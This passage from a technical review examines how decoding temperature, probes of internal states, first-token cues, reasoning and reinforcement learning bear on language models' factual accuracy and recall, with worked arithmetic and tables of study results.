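A simple model shows how these results fit together. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each one token long, and the model gives the likelier one a probability of p. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated, so that answers with probability p are right a fraction p of the time. Greedy decoding then scores p. Sampling at temperature 1 picks the likelier answer with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, so it scores p² + (1 − p)². The accuracy lost by sampling is

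p − p² − (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The table gives this loss and the losses at two other temperatures, all in percentage points. The last column shows how often a sampled answer differs from the greedy one.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Loss at 0.5 | Loss at 1 | Loss at 2 | Different answer at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 12.0 | 2% |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 25% |
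| 0.55 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 45% |

When one answer dominates, any temperature up to 1 makes little difference. When two answers are almost equally likely, sampling changes the answer almost half the time, but average accuracy hardly changes because greedy decoding is also little better than a guess. Temperature 1 reduces accuracy most when the model moderately prefers one answer. Testing only questions that greedy decoding gets right, as Fastowski and colleagues did, doubles the measured loss in the middle row from 12.5 points to 25.

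Temperatures above 1 are much more harmful than the table suggests, because real vocabularies have thousands of unlikely tokens. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.98 and another 10,000 tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. Sampling picks the right token 98% of the time at temperature 1, but only 6.5% of the time at temperature 2. Much of Fastowski and colleagues' temperature range lies above 1, where even a dominant answer can become improbable. Top-p and top-k limit this damage by cutting off the tail of unlikely tokens.

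Other experiments mostly fit this account. *HalluHard*, a test of long conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, found that temperature had a negligible effect on hallucination. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o extracted facts from abstracts with an accuracy of 0.983 at temperature zero and 0.985 at temperature 2. However, the share of replies in the required format fell from 100% to 93.3%, so the accuracy at temperature 2 may leave out some of the harder abstracts. A small test of GPT-4.1-nano in *Grounded Optimization* (2026) found fewer errors at higher temperatures, with an average of 1.8 per document at temperature 1 and 2.5 at temperature zero, but the spread between documents was larger than either average.

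### Less randomness late in the sentence

Before chat models were common, researchers tried to get the benefits of sampling without its factual errors. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue a sentence and measured the share of named people, places and things in the continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. For their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, this share was 33.3% under top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and 20.9% under greedy decoding, but the greedy text was often repetitive.

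They reasoned that randomness does the most harm late in a sentence. Almost any grammatical opening is safe, but each added word narrows the range of true endings. One of their models wrote that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. Nothing is false up to the word "is", and the error lies entirely in what follows. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks top-p's pool of candidates as the sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the threshold is

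pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

where λ sets the rate of decay and ω is a floor. The threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, it falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches the floor at the twelfth. Lee and colleagues tested the method on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Decoding | Names not in the article | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 33.1% |
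| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, floor 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling recovered most of greedy decoding's accuracy with far less repetition. It also made fewer errors than ordinary top-p sampling with a lower p when the two produced equally varied text. Further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title before each sentence and the loss computed only on the sentence's second half, reduced errors more. This training cut the 530-billion-parameter model's error rate from 33.3% to 18.3% under ordinary top-p sampling, and adding factual-nucleus sampling lowered it to 14.5%.

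This reasoning applies to full sentences. If the reply is just a name, the fact starts at the first token, where the threshold is still at its highest, so the method offers little protection.

### Variation between runs and visible uncertainty

Individual answers can change a lot between runs while the average stays stable. If each of 1,000 answers were a coin toss, about half would change from one run to the next, but the total score would typically vary by only about 1.6 percentage points. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) shows the same pattern in a simulated shopping study with 1,000 runs at each temperature. At temperature 1, the average of the model's sampled choices nearly matched the average of the probabilities behind them, but the choices varied far more from run to run than the probabilities did.

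Lowering the temperature reduces this variation, which is useful when a system has to treat similar cases alike, but it also removes a sign of uncertainty. In the simple model above, a reader who asks five times at temperature zero gets the same answer every time, whether its probability is 0.98 or 0.55. At temperature 1, the reader has a 93% chance of seeing both answers when the probability is 0.55, and a 10% chance when it is 0.98. A reader who asks only once can't see this difference at any temperature, unless the reply itself expresses doubt.

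*The model student* reports a case in which GPT-4 described a nonexistent figure from a scientific paper in convincing detail. When the researchers repeated the request 24 times, GPT-4 invented nine more figures, which differed from one another. In the other 15 replies, it asked for a description or said that it could not provide the information. Comparing the replies made the problem obvious, although a single invented description would have looked authoritative.

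However, errors do not keep getting easier to detect as randomness increases. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 produced more answers with different meanings, but did not consistently help detectors tell hallucinations from correct answers. Some of the added variety was unrelated to error. For Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports how often such detectors rate a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one. As the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, this rate increased from 84% to 87% for SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other samples, and stayed at about 82% for semantic entropy. Resampling also can't expose a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

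### Who can still set the temperature

Users of several leading models can't follow the advice. Besides the restrictions on Claude Opus and Fable models, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can fail if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still lets users change these settings, but Claude Sonnet 5 does not support them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it will ignore them for that model, so a developer there could set the temperature to zero and get no sign that it had no effect.

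OpenAI's temperature rules for its GPT-5 series depend on whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-5 nano rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1, according to an error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A user's table in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". A developer who wants temperature zero from such a model has to turn off its reasoning, which may reduce accuracy more than the lower temperature improves it. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 points, while temperature made half-point differences in other models.

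## Correct answers that a model ranks first but does not produce

Changing the temperature or beam width changes which of a model's likely answers a user sees, but it helps little when the right answer has almost no probability. For one question, Gemma never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, yet a probe on its internal states scored that answer above every alternative. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues measured how often this happens and how much accuracy a system could gain by choosing the answer the probe scores highest.

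### A definition of hidden knowledge

The usual way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it once and grade the reply. Gekhman and colleagues rejected this because the reply depends on the decoding method and the wording of the question. They start instead from a list of plausible answers, some correct and some not, and a scoring function S that gives each answer a number. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of a question q, under S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

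K(q; S) = (pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, incorrect)) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

An external scoring function can use only the token probabilities that the model outputs. The study tested three such functions: the probability of the answer string, the same probability normalised for length, and the validator's probability of "True". An internal function can also use the model's intermediate computations, and the study used a probe for this. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average K than every external function, by a statistically significant margin.

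The Volvo question, here with all six candidates, shows how the counting works. Two are correct and four incorrect, so there are eight pairs.

| Answer | String probability | Length-normalised | Validator's "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
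| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines (wrong) | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis (wrong) | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

String probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The validator gets five pairs right and misses one because "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie. The result depends on the candidate list. If the list held only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four functions would score perfectly.

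### How the study measured it

Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from the public database Wikidata, to each of three models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions asked whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. The researchers chose these four kinds because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade.

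The candidate answers for each question were the greedy answer, 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and the true answer, which had to be added for 64% of questions because it was missing. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the candidates. Its accuracy was above 99% on 1,080 hand-labelled answers, but high accuracy is easier to reach when nearly all candidates are plainly wrong. The answers it accepted were correct 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the kind of question.

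The probe was a logistic regression on the model's internal state after the question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each question supplied that correct answer and one wrong answer, sampled at temperature 2. If the correct answers had instead come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe could have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question at all, which would not help rank several answers to the same question. The researchers trained one probe per layer and kept the one that did best on about 200 held-out questions.

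The probe beat the best external function in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by an average of 40% in relative terms (equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70). The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. The best external function was always the validator, so these figures compare the probe with the model's own judgment of each answer. The probe's lead over string probability was larger. Llama's gap is small mainly because its validator is good, and its probe was still well ahead of the two measures based on generating the answer.

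### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the true answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those without a correct sample. Counting only the cases where the true answer's string probability was also below 0.01 lowers the figure to 7.2%. This is unlikely to be luck. The grading totals for the marriage questions imply more than 200 distinct candidates per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the true answer first.

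The study then used each score to pick one answer from the samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the answer is chosen | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| One random sample | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable sample | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
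| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

A single sample at temperature 1 scored 7.9 points below greedy decoding, a much larger drop than Pan and colleagues found. These are obscure facts with many competing wrong answers, and sampling often picks one of them.

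Choosing answers with a probe gained 2.5 points over greedy decoding, and choosing the most probable sample would have gained 1.1 of those points without access to the model's internals. Adding the true answer to the pool gained another 8.3 points. This requires the answer key, so it is not a usable method, but it shows how much reranking loses when the right answer was never sampled. Drawing more samples is a slow remedy, because an answer with a probability of one in a million needs about 700,000 samples for an even chance of appearing once.

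The bigger loss comes from the probe's choices. A perfect selector would have scored 44.3, so for about a fifth of the questions the pool contained a right answer but the probe preferred a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of those right answers were lucky guesses that the model had no way to recognise. Gemma's results also show that ordering pairs well doesn't guarantee ranking a correct answer first. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but choosing by probe raised its accuracy by only one point. A correct answer that ranks above 199 of 200 wrong candidates has a K of 0.995 and still isn't chosen.

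### What a disagreement between probe and output can mean

*Inside-Out* interprets these results as knowledge that the model encodes but does not express. But a probe is trained on labelled examples, so its results might partly reflect what it learned from them, or it might only be better calibrated than the model's output.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at what such disagreements consist of. They used two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and true-or-false claims (CREAK). A "query" took whichever answer had the higher output probability. A linear probe, trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, gave a second answer. They then sorted the disagreements by how confident each side was:

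- In confabulation, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took the word from earlier papers and do not claim that the model intends anything.
- In heterogeneity, the query does better on some questions and the probe on others.

The last column below gives the accuracy of a weighted average of the two, with a dash where averaging did not improve on the probe.

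| Questions | Model | Query | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two were rarely both confident and in disagreement. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Queries on CREAK were about as accurate as chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would have changed the results considerably. Probes were well calibrated (answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time), whereas queries were badly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK. Combining the two helped in four of the six cases, so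 the output contained information the probe had missed.

The comparison also favours the probe, because only the probe gets training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, querying it beat probing the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ. The same imbalance affects *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to identify what kind of outside tool a request calls for. The probes were right on 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the same models did substantially worse when asked directly. But the researchers had invented the categories, and the probes learned them from 1,600 labelled examples, while the models were given four.

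Better calibration doesn't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, though. K depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence doesn't lower it if the order is right. Gekhman and colleagues add that a classifier that judges single statements can succeed by detecting uncertainty, since one can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They avoid this problem by comparing candidate answers to the same question, because a signal that only marks the question as hard applies equally to all of them and doesn't affect their order.

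### Whether the probe tracks truth

*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the source of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests with negated sentences, also argues that more training data cannot fully solve the problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements that people can label with confidence, and often nobody can reliably label the statements that would separate truth from properties such as being commonly believed.

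The same work argues that a probe's probability is not the model's degree of belief. Training penalises the probe for bad probabilities, but that penalty was never applied to the language model. On this view, the 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" is the probe's confidence, not Gemma's.

Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the two probabilities add up to about 1 and lie far apart. On LLaMA 30B, these probes were right 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that the probability that a claim has a property and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1 for any property, such as being both true and commonly believed, so consistency alone cannot identify truth.

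Gekhman and colleagues addressed narrower versions of this worry. They removed test questions from the probe's training data, so it could not have memorised their answers. They used the model's own mistakes as wrong examples, because a probe trained on invented ones might have learned only which answers the model gives low probability. Some of that risk remains, since a greedy answer is usually more probable than a mistake sampled at temperature 2. But in 9% of questions, the probe gave its top rank to a true answer that was never sampled. A probe that favoured probable answers would have ranked that answer last.

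These replies support the claim that the model's internal states contain information that helps identify correct answers, but they do not show that the model believes those answers. A property such as "often mentioned together with this product" could produce the same ranking. In the Volvo example, even a simple rule that prefers company names sharing a word with the question would rank both correct answers above the rest.

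### How much of the signal needs internal access

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs. This measure, AUC, resembles K but pools the pairs from all questions.

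However, the difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.89. The model usually scored valid conclusions higher than invalid ones, but even the invalid ones scored above the threshold for answering "yes". Subtracting the same constant from every difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples did about as well. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.980 from the output scores and 0.989 from the probe.

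When the models had to write a conclusion, the probe lost its advantage. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, against 0.818 for the probe. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect without examining the model's internals. Villuri and colleagues say that earlier studies lacked a control for such visible features.

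Other studies have also found that internal states add a modest amount of information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that they raised AUC by 0.002 to 0.060 over information available from the output. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), they improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt. That paper argues that the gain is small because correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and a model has no need to represent that relation.

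Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's internal states predict its own correctness better than another model's states do. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly from the internal state after the question alone. On factual questions, probes that read a different model's states did about as well for two of the three models tested. Models tend to fail on the same questions, agreeing about 80% of the time, so one model's states can show which questions another will find difficult. On questions where the models differed, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues also cite evidence from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that a model's internal states look the same whether it retrieves a right or a wrong fact.

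These objections apply only in part to *Inside-Out*. A badly placed threshold can't explain its 40% gap because K doesn't depend on a threshold, and question difficulty can't explain it because difficulty is the same for every candidate answer. The weak point is the definition, which requires the probe to beat every external function, while the study tested only three. The logic experiments show that output scores can perform nearly as well as a probe, and a validator that is trained or given worked examples might close part of the gap. A control given only the text of the question and answer would show how much the ranking depends on wording.

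### Evidence from larger models

*Inside-Out* tested models only up to 9 billion parameters because sampling, grading and scoring so many answers takes a lot of compute. Evidence from larger models comes from studies with other designs, and most of it shows a smaller gap.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, so that they could select facts about things that appear exactly once in that data. They report that a probe of the models' internal states reached 84% accuracy on these facts, while the models' answers reached 54%. These figures may not be comparable, because the models chose among several options, while the probe seems to have chosen between two, given that it scored near 50% on unfamiliar facts. The trend with model size is more informative. On facts from web pages, without worked examples in the prompt, the probe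 was 13 points more accurate than the model's answers at 7 billion parameters and 8 points more accurate at 13 billion, but 2 points less accurate at 32 billion. With five worked examples, the probe was 5 points more accurate at 32 billion.

Ye and colleagues also tested the probes on facts from after the models were trained, keeping only questions that all three model sizes had failed. The probes scored 49% to 64% on these, apart from one result of 70%, compared with 71% to 85% on facts in the training data. This is some of the best evidence that a probe mostly reads information from the model and adds little of its own, since a probe with its own knowledge should have done well on both sets of facts.

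On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found that the gap was smaller in larger models but still 9.6% for Qwen3-32B. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) covers models of up to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. A linear model trained on their internal states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. The linear model too had examples that the language models lacked when writing their answers, but its advantage also appeared when those examples came from other statistics.

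None of these studies repeats the 1,000-sample test on a frontier model, and outsiders cannot read the internal states of closed models. Behavioral tests suggest that frontier models have the same problem. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that these models encode nearly all the facts tested but still often fail to recall them. In *Thinking to Recall*, a follow-up to *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that letting a model reason first produces correct answers that are otherwise practically out of reach. Unlike reranking, reasoning changes which answers the model can generate.

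## Errors that begin at the first token of an answer

A probe can show that a model encodes an answer it does not produce, but not where in the answer the model goes wrong. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for that point by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model finish by greedy decoding. They took the idea from research on people, who can often retrieve a word on the tip of the tongue after hearing its first sound. The analogy is loose because, as *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) points out, tip-of-the-tongue states are a minority of the cases in which someone fails to recall a word that they can recognise.

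### Supplying the first token

The worked example shows why this might help. Greedy decoding begins with A, which has a probability of 0.36. If the real author is B with the first surname, supplying B is enough, because the model then gives that surname a probability of 0.9. The cue fails if the real author has the second surname, which has a probability of only 0.1 after B.

Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on about 12,000 English trivia and web-search questions. They kept only questions whose answers had at least two tokens, so the first-token cue was never the whole answer. Another model graded the replies.

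When Llama 3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, the entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of its uncertainty, was highest at the first token of the answer and then dropped sharply. First-token entropy predicted whether the answer would be right almost as well as average entropy over the whole answer did.

The cue corrected between 22% and 49% of each model's errors, and at least 40% in 13 of the 16 models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them. It also turned some right answers wrong, from 4% for Llama 3.1 70B to 37% for the smallest Gemma model, though every model gained overall. Whether the cue corrected an error depended on how highly the model had originally ranked the right first token.

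| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2nd to 5th | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6th to 50th | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51st to 1,000th | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000th | 13.6% | 30.3% |

In the top row, the model had already chosen the right token, so the cue changed nothing and the 5.5% is presumably noise.

Other ways of starting the answer did not help. A random token lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average, and a neutral opening such as "Given the question, my answer is:" made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also tried the most probable wrong token. On TriviaQA questions where Llama 3.1 8B had such a candidate, it scored 66.3% with no cue, 86.1% with the right token and 51.7% with the wrong one. The comparison between right and wrong tokens is weaker than it looks, because when the model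 was going to answer wrongly, its most probable wrong token was usually the one it had already picked, so supplying that token had little chance of correcting the answer.

More than half of the errors remained even with the right cue. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found the same limit inside the model in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with the same main title. They could often read the right first token from a model's middle layers, but another token outscored it at the output. When they raised the right token's final score to a level typical of successful answers, it ranked first in most of the failures in most of the models they studied, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

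### Whether the cue gives the answer away

One objection is that the cue gives away part of the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may still say "Paris" on hearing that it starts with P. The data partly support this objection, since the gain was larger when the first token contained more characters.

Sok and colleagues had the two larger Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a cue. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 60% of the errors on questions that the model got right at least once in those attempts, and 27% of the rest. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 61% and 34%. So the cue mostly helps with questions that the model can answer on its own, although the cue and the repeated attempts may both simply be fixing the easier questions.

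A crossed-cue control is the better reply. The researchers took questions where the right first token was outside the model's own candidates, defined as the top tokens holding 95% of the probability. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a city. If the answers were Paris and London, they tried each question once with the first token of "Paris" and once with the first token of "London". Every token therefore served once as the right start and once as a wrong one, which cancels any effect of the token itself. The main results cover questions where the model had given the two starts similar probabilities, within a factor of about 2.7.

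If the cue were only a hint, the model should continue both starts with equal confidence. The second column below shows how often it continued the correct start more confidently, that is, with lower average entropy. The other columns show the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Right start more confident | No cue | More confident start | Right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
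| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

If the start acted only as a hint, the second column would be 50%, so the models do respond to whether a start fits the question. But the preference is modest, and for most models the wrong start won on more than a third of questions. The models also abandoned their original answer about as often after the wrong start as after the right one. Association between question and answer alone could produce some of this preference, as with the probe in *Inside-Out*, although matching questions on finer types, such as city or country, reduced it only slightly.

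### Searching for the right start without the answer

A usable method would have to find the right first token without being given it. For Llama 3.1 8B, Sok and colleagues took the most probable token beginning with each of the 26 letters and ten digits, completed all 36 answers greedily, and chose one using the model's own probabilities. Scores are based on exact matches on 13,635 questions, here including those with one-token answers.

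| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Most common of 16 samples | 51.6% |
| 36 starts, most probable whole answer | 52.2% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 53.0% |
| 36 starts, most probable continuation | 45.7% |
| 36 starts, perfect choice | 64.2% |
| Right first token supplied | 64.9% |

The search nearly always found what the cue would have found, since a perfect choice among the 36 answers scores almost as well as the cue, but the method often failed to select the right answer. When greedy decoding had begun with the wrong character, the model continued the right character more confidently than the median of the other 35 starts in 83% of questions, but more confidently than its own wrong choice in only 40%. Confidence can separate a right start from an arbitrary one, as in the crossed-cue control, but here the right start has to beat the answer the model already favours.

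### Encoding and recall in frontier models

The cueing study covers open models because it requires control over how the reply begins. Calderon and colleagues developed a test that also works on closed models. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked about each one in several ways. They collected eight responses per question from each of 13 models.

In the encoding test, the model is given the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words, and either continues it or answers a direct question about the next fact. A fact counts as encoded if most of the gradable responses to either task are right, with reasoning switched off. In the recall test, the model answers four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. If the article says where Oasis played its first show, for example, a reversed question asks which band played its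 first show at that venue. A fact counts as recalled only if the model gets all four questions right most of the time.

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

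The definitions account for some of this gap. Encoding requires success on one of two tasks, while recall requires success on all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but recalling only 66%, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Real results are not independent, so this example overstates the effect, but the gap still does not directly measure how much harder recall is.

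Other results don't depend on that asymmetry. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, a gap of 5 points. Under the same definition, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited, a gap of 21 points. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, yet reversed questions were no harder for the models in multiple-choice form. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that a model encoded but did not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts that it did not encode.

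### What reasoning makes reachable

A single answer shows little about what a model could have said. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then for one question

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in one sample has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Pass@k, averaged over many questions, therefore measures which answers a model can reach, but not which ones a user will get, because someone who knows the answer has to pick out the right sample.

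Gekhman and colleagues compared pass@k with reasoning on and off in the same models, for up to 100 samples. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and the gap often widened with more samples. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, pass@k nearly doubled. Most of the questions in both sets require no deduction, so the researchers looked for other ways reasoning could help.

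Reasoning before answering helps partly because it gives the model extra computation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning was replaced with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its single-answer accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, very long filler was counterproductive, and no length of filler matched real reasoning.

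The content of the reasoning also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k. For instance, the model answered wrongly when first asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly when given its own list of the earlier kings.

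When the model invents such facts, its final answers are less likely to be right. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of that difference, but a smaller gap remained among answers to the same question.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not by default produce the reasoning that best helps them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to do better.

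### Training a model to recall

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall when a model answers without reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to answer factual questions directly. For each training question, the model sampled five short answers, and a larger model marked each right or wrong. Training then raised the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowered the probability of the rest. The researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the models could not have learned the tested answers during training. The table gives accuracy under greedy decoding before and after training.

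| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain was about 27%. Performance on SimpleQA did not improve, probably because the models were so rarely right on it that training had almost nothing to reward.

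To see which errors the training repaired, Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from the models before training. On Natural Questions, training repaired about 52% of errors where 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, and about 84% where at least 65 were correct. Where no samples were correct, it still repaired 6% to 13%. A model may still be able to produce an answer that never appears in 128 samples, since an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a better than even chance of being missed. *Inside-Out* used a much stronger test, with 1,000 samples.

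The questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples were the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. As training continued, the model gave a few right answers, and each one was rewarded.

The pass@k curves suggest that training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. One or two samples from a trained model often did as well as 16 or 32 from the untrained one, but the gap between the models was much smaller at 256 samples. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only marginally, and varying the number of votes from 8 to 64 made no meaningful difference, because voting cannot select the correct answer when a wrong one is more common.

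The size of the gain is less certain. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, and accepted 56 and 64, while the automatic judge accepted 45 and 59. In this small sample, the gain was 8 points by human grading and 14 by the judge's, because the judge wrongly rejected more of the answers from before training. Some of the reported improvement may come from answers that are easier to grade.

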